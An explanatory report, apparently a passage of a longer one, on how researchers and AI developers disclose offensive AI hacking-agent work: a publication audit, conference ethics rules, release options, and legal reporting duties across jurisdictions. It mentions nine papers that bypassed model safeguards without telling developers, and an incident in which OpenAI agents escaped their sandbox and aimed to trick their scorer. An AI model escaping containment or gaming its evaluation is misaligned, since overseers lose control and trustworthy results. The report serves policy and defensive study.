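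The same researchers took much more care over their own experiments. In 91% of the papers, they described at least one protection, such as an isolated network or a person who approves each command. These measures stop the agent from causing an accident in the laboratory, but a criminal can still run it somewhere else and approve every command.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as a countermeasure. Happe and Cito also tried a very generous count, which assumed that everyone who kept their code private did so for safety. It treated protecting the laboratory as a sign that the researchers had thought about misuse. On that count, 96% recognised the risk and 70% acted on it. The true figure for deliberate restraint is probably between 15% and 70%, because some researchers keep code private for commercial reasons or never get round to publishing it.

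Researchers who released code or prompts acknowledged misuse in 70% of their papers, compared with 44% for those who released neither, and they gave defenders advice more often. This may be because publishing a tool makes people think about who will use it.

Researchers bypassed a model's safeguards in nine papers, but none of them reported the bypass to the model's developer. The nine include both of the early studies that Happe and Cito used in their search, one of which they wrote. Happe and Cito think researchers now treat a bypass as a routine step in getting an experiment to run. But a bypass also exposes a weakness in the product that only the developer can fix.

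The audit covers what researchers wrote, which may differ from what they did. For example, a researcher may have warned a developer privately without mentioning it in the paper. Happe and Cito also didn't measure whether anyone misused the released code, and they note that most of the agents automate well-known attacks.

Happe and Cito left out benchmarks, evaluations of what models can do, programs that only write exploits, and companies' reports on real attacks. Their percentages therefore don't directly cover AISI's evaluations, Anthropic's exploit tests or ExploitGym, the publications closest to restricted testing. An institute may be more careful than a university group because it has security staff, but it may also have more dangerous material to publish.

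### What conferences can enforce

Academic security researchers compete to present at a few conferences, which gives the organisers some power over what researchers publish. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six conferences and found that all reserve the right to reject a paper over ethics. The rules differ a lot in detail, and two conferences give authors only a sentence or two of guidance.

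The USENIX Security Symposium, which has the most demanding rules, requires two appendices. In the first, authors identify everyone the research could affect, list the harms they have reduced and those that remain, and explain why they decided to do the work and to publish it. In the second, they list the artifacts (the code, data and other materials behind the results) and tell reviewers how to get them. The organisers can reject a paper without review if either appendix is missing.

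For a hacking agent, these two requirements conflict because the ethics appendix may give a reason to withhold the code, while the open-science appendix requires authors to justify not sharing it. USENIX accepts some reasons for withholding an artifact, including the risk that attackers will use a method before defences are in place. In its separate call for artifacts, USENIX mentions zero-day exploits as a possible exception but expects authors to share everything else. It also warns that an accepted paper will lose its place if the authors withhold artifacts without a satisfactory reason.

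This exception suits an exploit better than an agent. Researchers can release an exploit once people have installed the patch, but there is no comparable date for an agent that works on many targets.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also requires an ethics section in every paper, though authors with nothing to discuss can write "None". It encourages authors to share artifacts but doesn't require it. Authors who have found a flaw must normally tell the maker before the deadline for responding to reviewers. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* requires an ethics section only for papers that raise possible concerns. Authors who can't share an artifact in full can provide a partial, synthetic or redacted one. Only the assigned reviewers may use the artifacts during review, and a reviewer who misuses them can face a ban. Authors can therefore have reviewers check sensitive code without publishing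 it.

Conferences can easily check that a paper has an ethics section, but judging its content is much harder. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 security researchers for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. They report that after USENIX Security made ethics sections mandatory in 2025, it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Two junior researchers told them they had copied text from other papers or used a language model to write their ethics sections.

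Several conferences have research ethics committees, but these normally see a paper only if a reviewer flags it, after the experiments are over. The committee can recommend rejection, but the conference chairs decide. One interviewee had seen a paper that one leading conference rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted.

Preprints weaken the rules further, because both USENIX and the IEEE symposium let authors post them during review. The code may therefore be public for months before anyone objects, and rejecting the paper doesn't take it down. Conferences have sometimes accepted a controversial paper with a warning on its first page, but one senior researcher told Hantke and colleagues that the preprint often circulates without the warning.

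A rejected paper that appears elsewhere could still help an attacker, because someone looking for working code has no reason to care where the paper appeared. Some interviewees weren't worried about such papers and said these have "basically no impact", which may be true of their effect on an academic career.

In the audit, 68% of the papers from the preprint search came with public code or prompts, compared with 40% of the peer-reviewed papers. The preprints also discussed ethics more often, so they were not simply a way to avoid scrutiny. The audit covered so few papers that both differences could be due to chance. Companies and government institutes can avoid conference rules by publishing on their own websites.

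The rules can still influence researchers who hope to present at these conferences and know the requirements before they post anything. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap they found, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing a risk without reducing it. They want conferences to ask authors directly how they will release their code and what they have done to help defenders.

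### What each release choice gives up

Researchers and companies have found many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Each offers some protection but makes the work somewhat harder to check.

| Release choice | What outsiders can check | What an attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| All code and prompts | The whole experiment, while the same model is available | A capable model |
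| Prompts without code | The instructions, but not how the software affected the results | The software |
| Totals only | Very little | The flaws and the method |
| Code on request | The experiment, if the authors reply and agree | The code, unless a recipient shares it |
| Private test tasks | The scoring method | The tasks and their solutions |
| Harness for approved customers | Nothing, unless they are customers | The harness, unless a customer leaks it |
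| Design without code | The approach, but not the exact results | Finished software |

Full release is easiest to justify when the attacks are already known. Cheng and colleagues published both the harness and the data for SCONE-bench, a test of attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Each task recreates an attack that had already happened, so the data gave thieves little they didn't already have. The harness is riskier because someone could try to adapt it to contracts that nobody has attacked yet. In simulation, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, which suggests how much a thief with a similar model might hope to steal.

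At the other end of the range, a publication can release little more than totals. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave aggregate figures and a few examples, and promised much more detail once users had widely installed the patches. It reported that reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious and found 90.6% of them to be real, a figure readers couldn't check. For one already patched flaw, in a cryptography library called wolfSSL, Anthropic said that an attacker could have set up a convincing fake of a bank's website, but it left the technical analysis for later. Publishing only totals seriously harms science unless the details follow, in which case the harm is small.

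Only four papers in the audit explicitly withheld or restricted code for security reasons, including two from 2024 about agents that exploited known and previously unknown flaws. Sharing code only on request depends on researchers who may be badly placed to manage it. Anthropic and OpenAI can check a customer's documents and monitor how they use a model, but a university researcher usually has only an email from a stranger and can't see what the stranger does with the code. The researcher may also change jobs and stop answering requests, leaving others unable to repeat the experiment.

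A private set of test tasks, like the 50 that Rodriguez and colleagues used, keeps the answers out of models' training data, but outsiders can't tell whether some tasks are broken or too easy. Testers could publish a few tasks when they retire them, so that readers can judge the quality of the rest. For an updated SCONE-bench, Cheng and colleagues instead used 12 attacks that came to light after the tested models' training data ended. Such tasks can be public and still be fair, at least until the next generation of models is trained.

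Anthropic keeps tighter control of the harness that it and its partners used with Mythos Preview. Since May, security teams at qualifying customers have been able to request it. The harness maps a program's code, sends out agents to look for flaws, sorts what they find and writes reports. Customers get a working harness without having to build one, but independent researchers can't easily tell how much of Mythos Preview's success came from the model rather than the harness. Anthropic could partly answer this without releasing the harness by publishing results for several models with and without it.

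*An Open Specification for Agentic Security Evaluation*, from the networking company Cisco, gives the design of the company's system for finding flaws, including eight main roles for agents and about 130 requirements, each with a reason. Cisco said it kept the source code private because the code depends on its internal systems and wouldn't run anywhere else, rather than for safety.

Cisco expects users to give the design to an AI coding agent, which then builds a version for them. A criminal could do the same. In a biology experiment by Muthupandiyan and colleagues, agents rebuilt one tool from an abstract, which suggests that a good description can be nearly as useful as the code when the tool is simple. Researchers who publish their prompts but keep their code private should expect the same problem. Two teams that build from Cisco's design will end up with different systems, so neither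 can reproduce Cisco's own results. Releasing a design without code may therefore hinder other scientists more than it hinders attackers.

Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) reports that in July Cisco offered two small models, called Antares, for download by people it had verified as defenders. The models find the files in a program that are likely to contain a flaw. In Cisco's tests they scanned 500 collections of code in about 15 minutes for less than $1, while GPT-5.5 took about five hours and cost more than $100. Cisco held back a larger version, which it plans to build into its own products.

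Defenders can run Antares on their own computers, so they don't have to send private code to an outside company. But as with any downloaded model, Cisco can't monitor or recall copies, so it can check users' identities only at download. How much that matters depends on what else is available. A week earlier, the bank Capital One had publicly released VulnHunter, a tool that looks for flaws from an attacker's point of view.

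### The case for open release

Security researchers have argued for decades that publishing attacks helps defenders. Staff at the security company Endgame made their own case for this in *Why we release our security research*, a post from February 2019, the week after OpenAI decided to withhold its full GPT-2 model. Elastic bought Endgame later that year and still hosts the post.

Endgame released two projects that an attacker could have misused. One was software that learned to alter malicious programs until an antivirus model no longer recognised them. The other, EMBER, was a dataset and a working antivirus model, which showed attackers how such products operate. Endgame's staff argued that defenders needed to see the weaknesses of these systems to fix them. They also thought open release kept researchers honest, since it is easy to train a model badly and report only its best results.

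The researchers set conditions for publishing their attacks. They published a defence with each one, warned affected companies early, and asked people with no stake in the release to argue through the worst case. They also said that evading antivirus software with their method would take a lot of work and that attackers had easier options.

However, they didn't want everything made public. They thought governments could rebuild GPT-2 anyway, but that unskilled attackers who rely on other people's tools probably shouldn't have it. They proposed that outside reviewers examine a dangerous model, confirm the science, and publish a report with advice on reducing the harm.

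The argument about honest science still holds, but the argument about effort is weaker now that AI agents can do much of the work that used to put attackers off. Pairing an attack with a defence works best when the defence is specific. Against an agent that tries hundreds of ordinary methods, the advice is mostly to install updates and protect passwords, which defenders have heard before.

### The case for gated release

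Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that older disclosure rules don't fit AI agents. Someone who writes an exploit for one product can warn its maker and wait for a patch, but someone who builds an agent has nobody in particular to warn, because the agent could attack almost anything. The agent's behaviour is also hard to predict, and people no longer need much skill to use it.

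They generally favour open-weight models, because defenders can inspect them and no company can cut off access. But they make an exception for models with offensive hacking abilities, and say developers should keep those weights closed, check who each customer is, and monitor what customers do. They recommend similar controls for the attacking components of research tools. They present restrictions partly as a way to gain time until defenders are better prepared or somebody invents reliable technical safeguards.

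Happe and colleagues also discuss who is to blame if a researcher builds an agent with good protections and a user later connects it to a more capable model that gets around them. They think it would be unfair to blame the researcher for something nobody could have foreseen.

However, researchers can now foresee that an agent they publish may become more dangerous as models improve. Happe and Cito's own agent, Cochise, became 16 to 25 times as successful when they used newer models. A weak result today is therefore poor evidence about what the same code will do in a year, although many researchers have defended publication on the grounds that their agents are too weak to be dangerous. Happe and colleagues also mention that in July 2026 an attacker used an open-source harness to break into Thailand's finance ministry.

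They acknowledge that gating has costs. A company that controls access can refuse legitimate defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models wouldn't analyse the attack on it. Most of the leading models come from American or Chinese developers, so researchers elsewhere depend on foreign companies and governments for access. Restricting one model also achieves little if an open-weight model with similar skills follows a few months later.

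The two positions partly overlap. Endgame's staff accepted that some models should stay private, and Happe and colleagues want most models to be open. They disagree mainly about tools for which no patch will ever exist. The case for restricting access is stronger for those tools, as long as they add something to what attackers can already download. If they don't, restricting them only hinders other researchers.

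### A test for each item

A paper is rarely safe or dangerous as a whole, so its authors need to decide separately whether to publish or hold back each prompt, program, transcript and set of results. Happe and Cito suggest that conferences ask "what concrete steps prevent it, and what residual harm is accepted?" Authors can turn that into five questions about each item.

1. Which claim in the paper does this item support, and would a redacted or smaller version support it equally well?
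2. Will the danger end on its own, as an exploit's mostly does once people install the patch?
3. How much would it save an attacker who already has the rest of the paper, the free tools online and next year's models?
4. What can defenders do with it, and does the paper explain how?
5. If only a few people need it, can the authors check who they are and send it to them directly?

Authors can often answer the third question with an experiment. Suppose the team that tested Heron wants to publish its harness. It could run Heron on a public cyber range twice, once with its own harness and once with the best free one. If the scores are about the same, publishing the harness gives attackers little and lets other researchers repeat the work. If Heron scores three times as high with the team's harness, attackers would gain roughly that advantage from a release. The team should then repeat the comparison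 with an open-weight model, which is what most criminals would have to use.

The team would handle the other items in the Heron paper differently. It can print the task instructions, but should leave out any wording that got around a model's safeguards and send that to the developer instead. It can show the exploit to reviewers in confidence and publish it after most customers have updated. Short extracts from the transcripts, with passwords, addresses and commands removed, may be enough to support a claim about how Heron behaved.

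The team should state in the paper what it is holding back and why, and set a date to review the decision. By then a patch may have made the withheld item harmless, or there may be no point in withholding it because a better tool is freely available.

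## What does the law require to be reported, and what may stay confidential?

Most disclosure about restricted testing is voluntary, but the largest AI developers now have some legal duties. California and New York require them to publish summaries of their risk assessments and to report serious incidents to officials. In the EU, officials also receive some test transcripts, which they must keep confidential.

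### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators.

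A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Cyberattacks count only if the model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight". An attack by a gang using a stolen exploit would probably fall outside this definition, however much damage it did, because people would be directing it.

A summary could satisfy SB 53 by giving only the total score and the kind of attack, the first two levels of the ladder of detail. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. These redaction rules apply only to documents that the law requires. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face incident apparently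 wasn't one of them, so OpenAI could leave out the prompt without giving a reason.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendment (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) copies most of California's rules on publication and redaction. It exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research.

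The EU's AI Act sets broad duties, and developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can show that they meet them by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Under the code, developers publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

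The code also limits how long a developer can delay publications by outside evaluators who test models already on the market. In the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the limit is 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

### What officials receive in confidence

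Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The requirement includes models that the public has never seen. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need them, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. New York has similar rules, and an office in its Department of Financial Services receives the summaries.

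Both states also exempt incident reports from public records requests, but officials can share them. California officials can send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after they "strongly consider" the risks to security and trade secrets.

The EU code requires much more. A developer must give the EU's AI Office a report by the time it releases a model. The report must include all the relevant test results, an explanation of how the developer got the best performance out of the model, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For a hacking test, these samples could be full transcripts. The developer must also include any other transcript that matters for understanding a risk, and supply more random samples if the AI Office asks.

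Suppose Heron's developer releases it in the EU and reports the ten attempts on the simulated freight company, four of which succeeded. If five of the ten transcripts are picked at random, the chance that none records a successful attack is C(6,5)/C(10,5) = 6/252, or about 2%. So the AI Office would almost certainly receive at least one complete record of a successful attack, possibly before the maker of the file-transfer server had a patch.

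The code has no exception for unpatched flaws. Developers can redact the report only where national security law requires it. Officials have good reason to want the transcripts, since a score alone can hide cheating or a refusal. They could still get most of that benefit if developers withheld the details of an unpatched flaw until the patch was out.

The AI Act's confidentiality rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires EU officials to protect what they receive, including trade secrets and source code. The code calls for a "sufficiently secure channel" if the developer doesn't publish the report. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but the AI Office will still hold attack records from several competing developers, which makes it an attractive target.

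### Deadlines and penalties

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU code and AI Act | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

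The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the EU penalty for developers that break the AI Act intentionally or through negligence. That penalty is far larger than the American ones. A $1 million American fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer big enough to face it.

California and New York define a reportable incident narrowly. Stealing a frontier model's parameters counts only if it leads to death or injury. The other categories are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

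The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted only under the last category, if at all. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and aimed to trick the scorer, but lawyers could argue over whether this deceived the developer and whether it raised the risk of a catastrophe.

The EU code fits the incident better, since it covers serious cybersecurity breaches that a model causes directly or indirectly. The initial report describes the harm and the chain of events. A final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must also analyse its causes, including the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. That gives officials the kind of detail OpenAI left out of its public report.

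However, the AI Act may not apply to every model involved. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. This could exempt the internal model behind most of the agents, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The code covers how developers should manage risks throughout a model's development, but following it is voluntary.

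### China's 48-hour rule

A duty to report can put attack records in the hands of a government that wants to use them. The best-known example is a Chinese regulation on software flaws that took effect in September 2021. Under it, companies that make network products, including software, must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The report includes the product, the affected versions, the technical characteristics of the flaw and the harm it could do.

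The regulation also generally bars everyone else, including researchers, from publishing a flaw before the maker has a fix, releasing tools made specifically to exploit it, or giving details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the maker. It encourages them to report flaws to the ministry as well.

In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used open-source software, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the software. Chinese media reported that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't told it promptly. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they should report flaws to the ministry early.

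The Chinese government presents the rule as a way to get flaws fixed quickly. Critics think it also supplies flaws to the country's intelligence agencies. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national emergency response centre, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency. This is good evidence that spies could obtain the reports, but it doesn't establish that they have used any particular flaw from them.

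Microsoft provided indirect evidence in 2022, when it said that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and that the new rule was a likely reason. But hackers working for several countries were using more zero-days in 2021, and security companies were getting better at detecting them. A Chinese group had attacked Microsoft's Exchange email software with zero-days in early 2021, months before the rule took effect. The rule may well have helped Chinese hackers, but the public evidence isn't enough to separate its effect from the wider increase.

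AI testing increases the risk because models find so many flaws. If a foreign developer privately reports 50 flaws to a Chinese software maker, the maker has two days to pass them to the ministry but may need weeks to patch them. The developer could reduce the risk by agreeing with the maker on how quickly to report flaws and by leaving out working exploits, but it can't eliminate the risk without leaving the maker's customers unprotected.

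The EU has a narrower version of this duty. From 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to warn national authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. In 2023, dozens of security experts objected that governments could misuse or lose the details they collected about unpatched flaws. The danger is smaller than in China because the duty covers only flaws that attackers already use, so it wouldn't normally cover one that a model had just found in a closed test.

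### Export controls

Governments also use export controls to decide who can get attack tools. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of mostly Western countries that coordinates such controls, added rules on "intrusion software", software designed to get past a computer's defences. The rules cover systems that create, deliver or control intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

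Security researchers protested that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a company in another country. In 2017, the members exempted technology shared to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. The United States put the controls into force in 2022. An exception allows most ordinary security work without a licence, but many sales to governments such as China's still require one.

A tester can generally send a flaw report to a foreign software maker without a licence. It is less clear whether the tester can privately send a harness to a foreign research partner without one, especially if the harness can deliver exploits and control compromised machines. Posting the same harness publicly online is usually allowed, because American export rules generally exclude published software. The controls can therefore restrict a private sale, but they do little to limit open release, which would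 spread the harness much more widely.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves, forcing Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls restrict what foreigners can receive, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone until 1 July, so American defenders lost access too.

In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, treated the government's approach as licensing in practice. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement, but the government had also forced Anthropic's withdrawal and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of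 GPT-5.6.

A licensing law could specify who can read the attack transcripts from these early examinations and when officials must delete them. Under an informal arrangement, a developer has to negotiate those terms with the same government that can block its release.

### If a contractor's transcripts leak

None of the three AI laws sets detailed rules for how a contractor must store transcripts, or clearly requires the contractor to tell anyone if they leak. A contractor whose copy of the Heron transcripts was stolen wouldn't have to report the theft under California's or New York's law. Those laws require reports only from companies that train frontier models, and a leaked transcript isn't a reportable incident by itself. The frameworks that developers publish must cover the security of unreleased model parameters, but they don't have to cover the security of test records.

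The EU code requires outside evaluators to have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols in place", but doesn't define "appropriate". It is much more specific about unreleased model parameters. Developers are expected to encrypt the parameters, keep a register of every device that stores them, and set up alerts for when someone copies them to an unmanaged device. A contractor could apply the same three measures to its transcripts.

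The EU also requires developers to report incidents, but a leak would probably trigger this duty only after someone had used the stolen records to cause serious harm. By then, the maker of the vulnerable software would have lost the chance to prepare a patch.

Privacy law and contracts may require some reports that the AI laws don't. If the transcripts contain personal data, EU privacy law may require the organisation responsible for the data to notify a regulator within 72 hours. A developer's contract with its tester may also require prompt notice of a leak, but such contracts are rarely public. Irregular, a contractor, declined to say how many clients an error affected, which doesn't appear to break any of the three AI laws.

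The rules are clearer about keeping records than about protecting them. Developers that follow the EU code must keep incident records for at least five years and detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release. A description of an effective harness could still help an attacker ten years later.

New York could narrow the gap without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets the state office add reporting requirements for safety and transparency. The office could require developers to report any loss of attack records, including losses by their contractors, and to explain how those contractors store them. The makers of any unpatched software named in the records would need to learn of a loss first.
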